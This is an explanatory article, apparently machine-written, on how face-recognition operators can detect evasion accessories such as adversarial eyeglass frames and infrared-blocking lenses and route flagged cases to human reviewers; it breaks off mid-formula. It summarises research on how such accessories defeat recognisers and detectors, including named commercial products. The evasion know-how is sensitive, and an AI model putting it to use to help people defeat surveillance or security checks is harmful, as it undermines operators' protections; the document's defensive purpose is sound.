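# Detecting evasion accessories in face recognition and sending uncertain matches to human reviewers

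## How face recognition decides, and why evasion is easy to miss

Face recognition uses software to judge whether two images show the same person. Verification compares one new image with one stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a passport gate checks a traveller against their passport photo. Identification compares one new image with many stored ones, as when police search a custody database or a shop looks for banned customers among the people at its door. A watchlist is the set of enrolled faces that a system searches for among passers-by.

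Evasion means trying to keep a system from recognising one's own face, and impersonation means trying to make it recognise one as a particular other person. Showing the camera an artefact or an altered face to interfere with the system, for either purpose, is called a presentation attack. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of methods for hiding faces from recognition software, lists eyeglasses, hats, stickers, masks and bandages among the wearable means. All of these act before the camera takes its picture, so the system never has a clean image of the face that later software could recover.

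Operators can use presentation attack detection (PAD), software or hardware that judges whether a capture is a presentation attack, and they can pass doubtful cases to staff. The system raises an accessory flag when something suspicious appears to cover or alter the face. But a detector sensitive enough to catch most evaders will also flag people in ordinary sunglasses, and someone has to clear them.

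### From camera to decision

Face recognition software must first find a face in the picture and align it so that the eyes and mouth are roughly where the later steps need them. If it finds no face, it can't make a comparison.

The system then checks the image's quality. *Face Recognition* (2026), by Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition products, describes a "capture envelope" within which the software works as expected. The envelope sets limits on factors such as head angle, lighting, blur, resolution and covered features. Outside it, both failed matches and false matches become more common. Grother shows both rising as the head turns away from the camera, and he shows a 32-by-24-pixel image producing a high score between two different people. A system that can give instructions to the person in front of it will reject a bad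 capture and request another.

The system may then check for a presentation attack. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested software that detects these attacks for NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. Each algorithm gave an image a score from −1 (certainly no attack) to +1 (certainly an attack), and the image counted as an attack if its score passed a threshold. If an algorithm failed to process an image, the testers recorded an attack. That rule is sensible in a laboratory, where every image shows one cooperative person facing the camera, but it would cause too many false alarms on a busy street. Other detectors use extra hardware, such as a near-infrared lamp and sensor (near-infrared is light just beyond visible red). The order of the steps also varies, and some systems check for attacks at several points.

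A neural network now turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that stands for it, and the software compares this template with a stored one. The result is a similarity score. The scale of the score is peculiar to each product: Grother reports two recent algorithms comparing photographs of John Lennon about five years apart, where one returned 6803.72 and the other 0.4118, and both results were strong matches. (Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same pair.)

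To interpret a score, the system therefore needs a match threshold, the score at or above which it declares a match. According to Grother, the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy. Depending on the result, the system may then open a gate, alert a guard by phone, send an analyst a list of candidates, or do nothing.

An accessory acts in the middle of this sequence by changing the template, and therefore the score. An impersonator needs to raise the score against one chosen person, while an evader needs to lower the score against their own stored image. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) is the international standard for testing PAD. In the standard's Czech edition, ISO/IEC (2024) point out that an impostor has to get past attack detection, pass the quality checks and then match somebody, whereas a "concealer" (the standard's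 word for an evader) faces the first two hurdles but does not need to match anybody.

Face recognition can still identify many people in sunglasses, which is one reason to keep the accessory flag separate from the match result. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched with later photographs, using 15 algorithms from around 2023. A 2008 picture of him in sunglasses still returned the right portrait in first place with a high score.

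### Two pairs of error rates

The false match rate (FMR), one of two error rates in matching, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares a match. According to Grother, Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for face unlock on its phones. At that rate, a false match on a phone is unlikely, because a stranger who picks it up gets only a few comparisons. But if an entrance used by 10,000 people a day checks each of them against a watchlist of 1,000 faces, the system makes 10 million comparisons, and on average ten of them are false matches. Identification therefore needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against false matches, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*.

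The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the system fails to match. If phone owners make 1,000 honest attempts and 10 fail, the FNMR is 1%. Raising the match threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) but raises the FNMR. Edakoth and colleagues put the FNMR of modern systems below 1%, at an FMR under one in a million, for images typical of government use. These low error rates apply to people whose faces the camera can see. An operator can infer little from them about someone who has chosen an accessory to avoid being matched.

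Attack detection has its own two error rates. The missed-attack rate, which the standard calls APCER, is the share of presentation attacks of one type that the detector passes as genuine. If a tester presents one kind of mask 200 times and the detector passes it 10 times, the APCER for that mask is 5%. The false-flag rate, or BPCER, is the share of genuine captures that the detector flags as attacks. If the detector flags 50 of 5,000 genuine captures, its BPCER is 1%.

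The words "of one type" matter because an overall detection rate for "accessories" can hide a type that the detector always misses. ISO/IEC give the example of two detectors that face ten types of attack. One catches 90% of attacks overall because it always catches nine types and never catches the tenth. The other catches 85% of attacks of every type. The first detector has the better average but is worse for security, since an attacker who learns of the tenth type can get past it every time.

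Under the standard, a presentation is an attack because of its goal, which a camera cannot record. A banned shoplifter and a man with a headache may wear the same wraparound sunglasses. The same detector will therefore have a much lower false-flag rate on a test set of bare faces than at a shop door in August, when many ordinary customers wear sunglasses.

Setting the threshold to detect more attacks also raises the false-flag rate. Ngan and colleagues contrast automated passport gates, where most travellers are honest and the operator wants few false flags, with access to bank accounts, where a missed attack is expensive and the bank can tolerate turning away some real customers. Either choice can be right, but the detection rate and false-flag rate that an operator quotes must come from the same setting.

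### At a gate the failure shows, on a watchlist it does not

In *Facing the Facts to Keep Our Biometrics Secure*, Ngan describes disguising herself as the television character Ron Swanson with a wig, a false moustache and a lot of make-up. The disguise evaded her phone's face recognition, but the only effect was that she couldn't unlock the phone.

Every gate works this way. The person in front of the camera wants something, and the system withholds it until a match succeeds. A failed match stops the wearer and brings in whatever the designers have put behind it. The standard mentions a PIN, a password, or a 30-second wait before another try, and at a border there is usually an officer nearby. ISO/IEC go so far as to say that a border control system under an officer's constant watch does not necessarily need PAD, while a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone probably does. The serious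 threat at a gate is impersonation. (There are odd exceptions. Someone whom others are forcing to unlock a phone may want the match to fail.)

A watchlist system works the opposite way. The people in front of the camera aren't asking the system for anything, and it lets everyone through unless it finds a match. A false match therefore stops an innocent person, which is a false alert. When an accessory prevents a listed person from being matched, the system discards the comparison and moves on to the next face, just as it does for the thousands of people who were never on the list. It raises no alert and opens no case, so no reviewer ever sees the evader. The standard's definitions include a note that, with a block-list, a concealer may want the system to return no identity in order to avoid scrutiny by a human operator.

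In the usual arrangement Edakoth and colleagues describe, the human reviewer begins only after the algorithm has finished its comparison and made a decision. If the system passes on only matches, reviewers can remove false alerts but cannot recover people the algorithm missed. Adding reviewers or training them better does not remove this limit.

The operator's own records are also of little help in finding misses. Staff see every false alert and can count them, but a miss leaves no entry, so a day without alerts could mean that no listed person came in or that several came in disguised. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that accuracy with uncooperative people in uncontrolled settings is much lower than at phones and passport checks, and also harder to measure. An operator has to stage misses to measure them.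 The standard therefore requires that the person wearing the accessory in a full concealment test already be enrolled, because a failure to match someone who isn't enrolled proves nothing.

Evasion can go unnoticed when agencies issue documents, as well as on street cameras. Ngan and colleagues identify enrolling again under a different name as a second purpose of evasion. An agency that searches its database for duplicates before issuing a document is in effect using everyone already enrolled as a watchlist, so someone who evades the search looks like a first-time applicant.

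A search that an investigator runs by hand falls between a gate and a watchlist. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings for such a search: how many top matches to return, and how similar a stored image must be to appear among them. With the similarity setting at zero, the investigator always receives a list, however poor the scores. An evader then has to distort their face enough to drop off the list, which is harder than scoring below a threshold. This approach does not scale to a crowd. Grother gives the example of an investigator whose policy is to review up to eight candidates per search. At an entrance with 10,000 visitors a day, staff following that policy would have to review up to 80,000 faces daily.

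The accessory flag can reveal misses that would otherwise go unnoticed because it does not depend on the match score or the person's identity. If the detector finds something hiding the face, it can raise a case for staff to review even when the search has found nobody. However, none of the algorithms in NIST's test could detect every type of attack.

### Two kinds of case for staff

Systems also send human reviewers borderline matches, whose scores are too close to the match threshold for an automatic decision. In one of Grother's illustrations, the threshold is 3.0 and the top two candidates score 3.142 and 2.998. A strict rule shows the reviewer only the first, because the second falls short by 0.002. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, searches often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to tell true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Algorithms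 have improved considerably since then, so the share is probably smaller now, but the problem remains.

When a match is borderline, a reviewer has to decide whether two images show the same person. This requires both images side by side, some skill at comparing unfamiliar faces, and perhaps a better photograph or an identity document. With an accessory flag, the reviewer is judging whether something is hiding the face, and there may be no second image to compare because the search may have returned nobody. The useful response is to have a member of staff ask the person to take off the glasses, then capture a new image and run the search again.

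Confusing an accessory flag with a borderline match causes problems either way. A reviewer who receives an accessory flag on a screen built for comparing faces has nothing to compare, and will either let the person through or treat them as a suspect. If the reviewer responds to a borderline match by recapturing the image, the result may be a second clear picture of a bare face that leaves the match just as uncertain. When one person triggers both, recapture should usually come first, since an image without the accessory may settle the match without anyone having to compare photographs.

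Recapture is possible only while the person is still there. ISO/IEC note that some detection methods are too slow for real-time use and may deliver a result hours or days later. At a gate, a late result can still support an investigation. For a watchlist at a station entrance, a flag that arrives the next morning comes long after the person has left.

Lowering the match threshold instead of using an accessory detector would help only with partly successful evasion, where the accessory lowers the score slightly and leaves it in the borderline band. If the accessory works well, the evader's score falls among those of ordinary strangers, and a threshold low enough to include it would also match many of those strangers.

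### The daily review load

The number of accessory flags that staff must clear in a day follows from four quantities:

$$L = N\,[\,p\,d + (1-p)\,f\,]$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who pass the system in a day, $p$ is the prevalence (the share of them who are evaders), $d$ is the detection rate (one minus the APCER for the accessories in use), and $f$ is the false-flag rate. The term $p\,d$ represents the evaders the detector catches, and $(1-p)\,f$ represents the innocent people it flags. The formula assumes one judgement per person. Checking many frames of each face, and flagging the person if any one frame is flagged, raises both $d$ and $f$.

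At most entrances nearly everybody is innocent, so the proportion of evaders, $p$, is very small. Even a detector that catches every evader cannot raise more true flags than there are evaders, while the number of false flags grows with the number of innocent people scanned. Roughly, once $p$ is below the detector's false-flag rate, more than half of all flags are false, however good it is at catching evaders.

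For the same reason, the load on staff is close to $N$ times $f$, and evaders add little to it. An operator can therefore choose the false-flag rate to suit the staff available. Ngan and colleagues suggest something similar for passport gates, where they would limit the false-flag rate to what the resources for secondary checks can handle. The detection rate at that setting may be disappointing. Watchlist alerts and borderline matches add to the load, and their number depends on the FMR, the length of the watchlist and the size of the crowd.

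## Printed eyeglass frames and the detectors trained to catch them

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that glasses with a patterned frame could make a face recogniser misidentify the wearer. Three of the researchers wore the frames and evaded recognition at least 80% of the time. Other frames, designed for impersonation, had mixed results. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich about 88% of the time, but a Middle-Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16% of the time.

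The recognisers in the wearing tests were simpler than a watchlist system. One covered ten people and the other 143, and each gave every face the name of somebody in its group, so evading it meant getting somebody else's name. The wearers also had complete knowledge of the recogniser's internals, which a shoplifter would rarely have. (The team did manage impersonation against a commercial product without that knowledge.)

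The researchers posted a follow-up online around the start of 2018 and published a revised version in 2019. Its best-known claim, in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), is that about five frame designs were enough for about 90% of the population to evade recognition. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) gives detailed results for ten designs, with which 92% of people could evade one recogniser and 94% another. These percentages describe only 43 people, because the recognisers covered 143 and the team used the other 100 to develop the designs. Nobody wore the frames, which software added to photographs. If the result did hold outside the laboratory, one skilled person could supply frames to many customers who knew nothing about face recognition. Staff would then see the same few patterns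 repeatedly, which might make them easier to learn.

The team also tested physical frames, with three wearers and four recognisers. In the 2019 version, the recognisers misidentified 97% of the video stills on average, and 81% in the least successful of the 12 attempts. Changing the lighting from dim, as in a corridor, to bright, as in a shop, made little difference. In five of the attempts, the recognisers still correctly named the wearer in between 2% and 19% of the stills, so a camera that compares many stills of each passer-by has some extra chances to catch the wearer.

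Frames made for one type of recogniser lost much of their effect on another. In the 2019 version, between 20% and 52% of the stills that had fooled one type also fooled the other. In the 2018 version, the range was 0% to 18%. An operator whose software is secret therefore has some protection, but the two ranges differ too widely to establish how much.

### Training the recogniser to cope

Ordinary glasses can also cause misses. Sharif and colleagues added ordinary-looking frames, with no attack pattern, to test photographs and found that one recogniser misidentified 7.81% of them and another 26.87%. They suspected this was because some people never wore glasses in the training photographs. They retrained both recognisers with two extra copies of every training photograph, correctly labelled and with ordinary-looking frames added. Neither recogniser then misidentified more than 4.60%. Two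 recognisers of a different design still misidentified 14% and 22% after similar retraining with many more copies.

This retraining teaches the recogniser to rely on the rest of the face, which is good for people who wear glasses, but it produces no accessory flag. Every digital evasion attempt against the retrained recognisers still succeeded, both with the new frames and with the 2016 method. The 2018 version describes the extra copies as labelled "attack" images, but the frames on them were ordinary, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on real attack patterns.

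The usual way to train on attacks is adversarial training. For each training photograph, software looks for the change that most increases the recogniser's error, and the recogniser then learns the right name for the changed photograph. In symbols, the training looks for settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

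where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ the right name, $f$ the recogniser, $L$ its error and $\delta$ the change. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the defender prepares for, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing it. In the standard version, $\Delta$ holds only faint changes spread over the whole picture.

Eyeglass frames leave most of the picture alone but can completely change the part they cover. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested standard adversarial training against frames that covered 6.5% of the picture, using a recogniser for ten people. Under strong attack, the best adversarially trained version gave the right name less than 40% of the time. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell by about 20 points, to below 70%. Another standard defence, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of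 the picture, scored below 20% even against fairly weak attacks.

Wu and colleagues therefore changed $\Delta$ so that the imagined attacker may put one rectangle anywhere on the picture and fill it with any pattern. The recogniser learns to identify people despite the worst rectangle the software can find. This defence doesn't produce a flag either. Ordinary glasses should do little harm to a recogniser trained this way, since its training includes much worse. According to *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, rectangle training improved robustness to the eyeglass frames by 80% on a recogniser that identifies people from a fixed group. But it failed against other attacks, such as patterned face masks.

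### The same attack in near-infrared

In 2023, Cohen and Sharif's *Accessorize in the Dark* showed that patterned frames can also fool near-infrared face recognisers. The researchers tested the frames on six recognisers, taking ten pictures of each of three wearers for each recogniser. Of the 180 pictures, 177 (98.33%) evaded recognition. There had been some reason to hope that near-infrared cameras would be harder to fool, because their pictures vary less with the lighting and have one brightness channel instead of three colour channels, which leaves an attacker less to work with. Coated lenses, which interfere with the camera's own infrared light, are a different method.

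The researchers had trained one of the six recognisers with Wu and colleagues' rectangles, but evasion still succeeded in 29 of its 30 pictures (96.66%). The training reduced successful impersonation from 96.66% of pictures on the undefended version to 36.66%. An impersonator must be mistaken for one particular person, while an evader can be mistaken for any of several hundred. A vendor who reports that a defence "reduces attacks" should therefore specify whether it reduces evasion, impersonation or both.

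These percentages come from conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the recogniser and stood in a single dark room. When Cohen and Sharif tried frames made for one recogniser on a different one, evasion succeeded in 0% to 63% of pictures. The recognisers also had no match threshold. Each returned the most similar enrolled person, and the researchers counted an evasion whenever this was the wrong person. An investigator who reviews the top eight candidates seems unlikely to find the right one here, because in the digital tests the wrong person led by an average of 0.35 to 0.50 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

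### Detectors that look for the attack

Even a better-trained recogniser can't alert staff to an evasion attempt, so the system also needs a detector. Sharif and colleagues built one as a second neural network attached to the first. Its input was the numbers that the recogniser computes partway between the picture and the answer, on the theory that an attack pattern disturbs them in a recognisable way. They trained it on 20 photographs of each of 170 people, plus an attacking version of every photograph. When tested on 20 new people, it missed no attacks and raised no false flags.

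With a sample of only 20 people, a detector that wrongly flagged 14% of innocent people would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false flags. Neither version of the study gives a separate false-flag rate for people in ordinary glasses. Every attacking photograph in the training set included frames. If few of the genuine photographs did, the detector may partly have learned to spot glasses, and it would then flag many innocent wearers.

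The researchers next assumed an attacker who had a copy of the detector and could look for frames that fooled both the detector and the face recogniser. Every evasion attempt succeeded against both recognisers the detector protected, and impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on one and 90% on the other. In the 2018 version, the researchers describe their defences, particularly the detector, as very effective against the 2016 attack and against new frames whose maker did not know about the defences. When the maker took the defences into account, attacks succeeded about as often as they had with no defences. This test used digital images, in which the attacker controls the frame's exact appearance, and a real camera would make the task harder. Even so, a detector's score against attackers who don't know about it is a poor guide to how it will perform after a year in public use.

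In *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, Xie, Luo and Lu (2023) argue that attackers can probably guess what kind of detector an operator uses but will seldom have an exact copy. Their own detector cuts the face image into nine pieces along randomly placed lines and checks each piece separately. One suspicious piece is enough to reject the whole image, so an attacker must get all nine past the detector without knowing where the cuts will fall. Xie and colleagues report that the detector caught nearly 100% of patterned glasses and hats when the attacker had not prepared for it, and that it resisted prepared attackers better than a standard detector did.

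Because one suspicious piece is enough to flag an image, every innocent person also has nine chances to be falsely flagged. If each piece of a genuine image had a 1% chance of looking suspicious, and the pieces were independent, about 8.6% of genuine images would be flagged ($1-0.99^9$). Ordinary glasses cover several pieces, so a boldly patterned pair could trigger a flag in any of them. Xie and colleagues also cite an earlier detector that caught 85% of attack glasses with a false-flag rate of 9.91%. At an entrance with 10,000 visitors a day, that rate would produce about 990 false flags daily.

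Another way to use random parts of the face is to cover one, run the recogniser again and check whether the answer changes. An answer that depends on one small area is suspicious. Ordinary clear glasses should pass this check, since covering them leaves most of the face visible, but large sunglasses may already hide so much that covering anything more changes the result. The check suits a gate, where the system checks for a particular person. At a watchlist camera, most people match nobody with or without the cover, and the informative result is a match that appears only when the glasses are covered. Speed is also a problem. Cohen and Sharif note that published defences against attack patches either work only with certain kinds of network or make recognition much slower.

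### Looking beyond the face

Most attack detectors examine only the cropped face. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, April 2026) uses the whole picture to detect an impersonation attack in which someone wears a T-shirt printed with another person's face. If the wearer hides their real face, the recogniser may process the printed one instead. The best of five earlier detection methods had an equal error rate of about 12.5% on these shirts, meaning it missed about 12.5% of attacks when set to wrongly flag the same share of genuine images.

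The new method uses a standard face detector and a standard person detector. It measures how far the top of the lowest face lies below the top of the highest person. A face printed on a shirt is at chest height rather than near the top of the body, so a large gap indicates an attack. Ibsen and colleagues tested the method on 1,608 attack pictures, taken with 100 different shirts, and on 152 genuine pictures of 19 people. The measurements for the two groups did not overlap, so a suitable threshold classified every picture correctly.

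Ibsen and colleagues found that threshold on the same pictures, and their method assumes that only one person is in view. That assumption is reasonable at a border gate that admits one traveller at a time. At a shop entrance, a father standing behind his small daughter would produce the same gap as an attack, as would a fan wearing a shirt with a singer's face on it. Ibsen and colleagues report no test of such shirts. The method also returns no result if either program finds nothing. They cite an earlier experiment in which patterned shirts hid their wearers from a person-finding program 57% of the time, so an operator should treat a missing result as a reason to check rather than as a pass.

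This detector would not catch patterned glasses, because the wearer's face is where it should be. For glasses, an operator most needs to know how often a detector wrongly flags people wearing ordinary pairs. Neither the Carnegie Mellon detector nor this 2026 one comes with that rate, and the 9.91% that Xie and colleagues cite is not specific to people in glasses.

### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

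Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist, argues in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that detection is not much easier than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong and does not have to work out who is behind the glasses.

A recogniser with a detector attached, $f$, either names the person in a picture or rejects the picture. It is robust up to distance $\epsilon$ if it correctly names the person in any clean picture $z$, and either gives that same name or rejects when shown any altered picture within $\epsilon$ of $z$. Tramèr uses $f$ to build a second recogniser, $g$, that does not have to reject altered pictures. Given a picture $x$, $g$ searches the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ until it finds one that $f$ accepts, then returns the name that $f$ gives it.

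If $x$ is an altered version of $z$ and lies within $\epsilon/2$ of it, the search can't fail, because $z$ is one of the candidates. Any other picture the search finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ and so within $\epsilon$ of $z$. For such a picture $f$ either rejects or gives the right name, and since $f$ accepted it, the name is right. So a good detector implies a recogniser that resists attacks of half the size. The search would take far too long for $g$ to be usable in practice, but $g$ is useful for testing claims about detectors. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he re-examined would, if their results were correct, imply recognisers far more robust than any that researchers had built.

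The same steps work for glasses if "within distance $\epsilon$" is replaced by "identical outside the frame area", and the halving then disappears. A detector that accepted clean faces and stopped every attack frame would imply a recogniser that named people correctly whatever pattern was on the frame. Such a recogniser is conceivable, since the frames in these studies cover only 6.5% to 8% of the picture and leave most of the face visible. Tramèr's argument therefore doesn't show that reliable detection is impossible for glasses. But an operator should be suspicious if a vendor claims that nobody can fool its detector when its recogniser fails against patterned frames.

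The argument also covers systems with human review, because "reject" can mean "send to a member of staff". If the frames fool both the detector and the recogniser, the case never reaches a reviewer. However, the argument requires $f$ to accept clean pictures, and an operator can relax that requirement by tolerating more false flags. A system that sent everyone to a reviewer would miss no attack at the detection step, but few operators could staff it.

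Wu and colleagues object that even perfect detection leaves open what to decide about a flagged picture. Their argument concerns a single picture, but at a staffed entrance someone can retake the picture without the glasses, so that the pattern is no longer in it.

### Would a reviewer notice the frames?

A reviewer can act on suspicious glasses only if they look suspicious or the system has flagged them. Sharif and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to look at pictures of glasses and say whether each design was real or the product of an algorithm. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 attack designs, all in the same shape but with different colouring. They judged 61% of the real designs to be real, and 47% of the attack designs. The designs from the 2016 method did worse, at 31% in their digital form. (An earlier round with 353 people gave similar figures for the real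 and the new attack designs.)

Treated as detectors, these participants caught 53% of the attack designs and wrongly flagged 39% of the real ones. Staff who relied on their eyes would stop many innocent people in unusual glasses. The most convincing 14% of the attack designs used for physical frames passed as real at least 60% of the time, as did the most convincing half of the real designs.

The study's results don't apply directly to a guard at a door, because participants saw flat pictures of frames rather than glasses on a face, and they knew that some of the designs were artificial. A guard has a better view but usually no reason to suspect anything. Frames that somebody could sell widely may be easier to notice, since participants judged only 38% of the designs meant for many wearers to be real, compared with 52% of those made for one person. They also judged frames that had to fool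 the detector as well to be real slightly less often than frames that did not (43% against 49%). A detector that a prepared attacker can beat may therefore still help a little, by forcing the attacker to wear something odder.

The researchers' practical advice does not require anyone to notice the pattern. In the 2018 version, they say they contacted the US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security checks, and suggested that travellers remove glasses, hats and possibly jewellery before face recognition. Cohen and Sharif similarly suggest that staff make sure faces are free of accessories, which they call relatively expensive but possible immediately. This works at a checkpoint, where staff can ask every traveller, but not at a shop door, where most people never stop.

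## Infrared-reflecting lenses and what different cameras see

Unlike patterned frames, which give a face recogniser misleading information, infrared-blocking lenses take information away, and only from some cameras. The best-known example is ID Guard, a lens coating from the online glasses retailer Zenni that reflects near-infrared light. Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025) presented it at launch as "a shield for your face". Zenni adds the coating to many of its ordinary lenses, including clear prescription ones, for $14.95. The coating leaves a faint pink sheen.

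Two smaller companies sell similar products. Reflectacles makes eyewear specifically for privacy, and its lenses absorb near-infrared light where Zenni's reflect it. Some of its frames also have a reflective material on them. Solir Optics (2025) announced sunglasses, starting at $70, with lenses designed to block more than 90% of infrared light between 780 and 2000 nanometres. (Visible light ends at roughly 700 nanometres.)

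Zenni has published several figures for its coating. On one page, Zenni says the coating reflects about 75% of light between 700 and 1050 nanometres, and also that it gives "up to 80% more" protection than standard lenses, which isn't the same as reflecting 80%. On another page, Zenni says the coating reflected up to 80% in testing. Morris, in *Reflectacles review doubles as a privacy PSA for readers navigating biometric tracking*, found a fourth figure on Zenni's support page, 80.44% between 700 and 1100 nanometres.

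### Why the eyes turn black

A near-infrared camera usually lights the face with its own lamp and records the reflected light. If the person wears glasses, the light that reaches the camera from the eyes has crossed the lens twice. If the lens lets through a share $T$ each time, the camera receives $T^2$ of the light it would get from the eyes without glasses. A lens that reflects 75% lets through 25%, so the camera receives about 6%. It receives 4% if the lens reflects 80%, and 1% if the lens blocks 90%, as Solir advertises its lenses do. All of these lenses look black next to a brightly lit cheek, so the differences between the makers' figures hardly matter.

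This calculation assumes that the lens stops the advertised share of light at the wavelength the camera uses. Apple's Face ID works at around 940 nanometres (CaraComp, *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses*, 2026), while night-time security lamps usually work at around 850 (CaraComp, *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses*, 2026). An average over a wide band, or an "up to" figure, doesn't guarantee that the lens stops that share at either wavelength. Some light also gets in around the edge of the frame and crosses the lens only once.

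Most of the light the coating reflects misses the camera, because the smooth, curved lens sends it off at an angle, as a mirror would. When the reflected light does reach the camera, the image shows a bright patch of glare where the eye should be.

According to Reflectacles' *Frame Info*, the reflective frame material on the Phantom and Ghost models bounces infrared light back to the camera in low light. This makes the frame appear very bright, and the glare can obscure the parts of the face around it. Several other Reflectacles models have the lenses but not the reflective frame, so results from testing one model may not apply to the others. On its *Phantom* product page, for a $208 pair, Reflectacles says that the frame doesn't reflect visible light, yet it recommends the glasses for blocking the wearer's face in phone pictures taken with a flash. Those pictures are taken in visible light,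 so it is hard to see how the frame would help.

### Why a colour camera still gets the face

The sensors in colour cameras also respond to near-infrared light, which would spoil the colours, so manufacturers normally put a filter in front of them. In *NIR Cutoff Filters*, the glassmaker SCHOTT offers glass that absorbs near-infrared for both stills and surveillance cameras. An ID Guard lens in front of such a camera removes light the camera would filter out anyway. If the lens is otherwise clear, the picture shows the wearer's whole face, including the eyes. Zenni acknowledges that the coating won't block systems that rely on visible light.

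Many security cameras take colour pictures through the filter by day, then move it aside and switch on an infrared lamp after dark. The same camera may therefore record a customer's eyes during the day but show two black ovals in their place at night. The nose, mouth and jaw remain visible at night, and they may be enough for a recogniser trained to handle covered eyes.

### Tests on phones

In 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*, the reporter Matthew Gault writes that he could not unlock an iPhone with Face ID while wearing ID Guard glasses. The glasses also blacked out the wearer's eyes in infrared photographs. Gault writes that there is "a good chance" that somebody could still run an ordinary daylight photograph through a database and get a match. This is a prediction and doesn't give operators a match rate.

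A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* got the same result with Reflectacles. Her iPhone failed to recognise her, and a colleague's Windows computer failed to recognise him. When she walked past an Imou home security camera, it still alerted her that it had detected a human. The alert shows only that the camera could tell a person was there. The reviewer didn't test whether any software could identify her from the camera's footage.

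Phones are particularly sensitive to these lenses. Notebookcheck explains that Face ID projects many infrared dots onto the face, reads them with a camera and unlocks the phone if the resulting map matches the stored one. A coated lens interferes with the dots in the middle of the map. Face ID normally also checks that the owner is looking at the phone, which it can't do if it can't find the eyes. A watchlist camera doesn't require people to look at it, so a failure to unlock a phone is poor evidence that the same glasses would hide someone from a watchlist camera.

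### Tests on video systems

IPVM, a trade publication that tests surveillance cameras, ran the test of infrared-blocking glasses that comes closest to conditions in a shop or on a street. The available account is second-hand, from CaraComp, which sells face recognition software and so has some interest in the result. CaraComp reports in both of its articles that five video-based systems all matched people wearing the glasses, and that a $25 pair of ordinary sunglasses performed no differently. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions* describes an earlier IPVM evaluation of eight vendors' products, with subjects who wore accessories and lighting that included infrared.

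The two articles are less consistent about infrared. In the earlier one, CaraComp first says that Face ID also recognised the wearer, then says that such lenses can block Face ID. The 404 Media and Mozilla tests both support the second statement, but they used named products, and CaraComp doesn't name the glasses that IPVM used. In the later article, CaraComp says that under an 850-nanometre lamp the glasses hid no more of the face than ordinary sunglasses would in low light. It also says that matches fell by about 90% in infrared tests, but doesn't make clear who ran them. These two claims are difficult to reconcile, and the 90% figure is too doubtful for an operator to plan around.

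The result for visible light is easier to believe because the optics predict it, and it fits Grother's search, which found him despite his sunglasses. IAPP's *Paid face search engine finds photos from across the internet* summarises a *New York Times* test in which PimEyes, a face search website, mostly identified journalists correctly even when they wore sunglasses or a mask. These results make *Zenni Blocks Facial Recognition with Rose Colored Glasses* (Doud, 2025) look too optimistic in suggesting that normal sunglasses will often stop visible-light matching where ID Guard can't.

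All five systems found a match, but the glasses could still have lowered every similarity score without taking any of them below its match threshold. An operator with a longer watchlist, and therefore a higher threshold, might then see misses that IPVM did not. Such an operator would learn more from the scores with and without the glasses than from the number of systems that matched.

Wearers' own trials have a different weakness, which is that they rely on what a person can see in the pictures. Morris, an editor at the *San Francisco Bay View* newspaper, wore Reflectacles' Ghost glasses with dark lenses in front of several cameras and gained confidence in them because he couldn't see his eyes in the pictures. But recognition software may still be able to recognize him from the rest of his face.

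The evidence is weakest for the cameras that the lenses affect most. Cohen and Sharif note that near-infrared face recognition is widely used for access control, but none of the reviewers tried ID Guard on an infrared door system with a list of enrolled staff. The lenses would probably cause some failed matches there, but these tests don't show whether the rate would be one in fifty or nine in ten.

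### How a system could notice the lenses

The most promising method is to take a colour picture and a near-infrared picture of the same face at the same moment and compare them. This is a form of cross-spectral detection, which means looking for differences between images made with different bands of light. It works because common types of lens behave differently in the two bands:

| Lens | In the colour picture | In the near-infrared picture |
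|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clear lens | Eyes visible | Eyes visible |
| Ordinary sunglasses | Lens dark | Eyes often visible |
| Clear lens with ID Guard | Eyes visible | Lens dark |
| Infrared-blocking sunglasses | Lens dark | Lens dark |

A clear lens with ID Guard stands out because few everyday objects are transparent to the eye but black in near-infrared. Infrared-blocking sunglasses are harder to identify because some ordinary sunglasses also block infrared light. This makes little difference to the operator, since staff can handle anyone whose eyes are hidden from both cameras as they would anyone else in sunglasses.

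Software could make the comparison with a simple ratio:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{nir}}/C_{\text{nir}}}{E_{\text{vis}}/C_{\text{vis}}}$$

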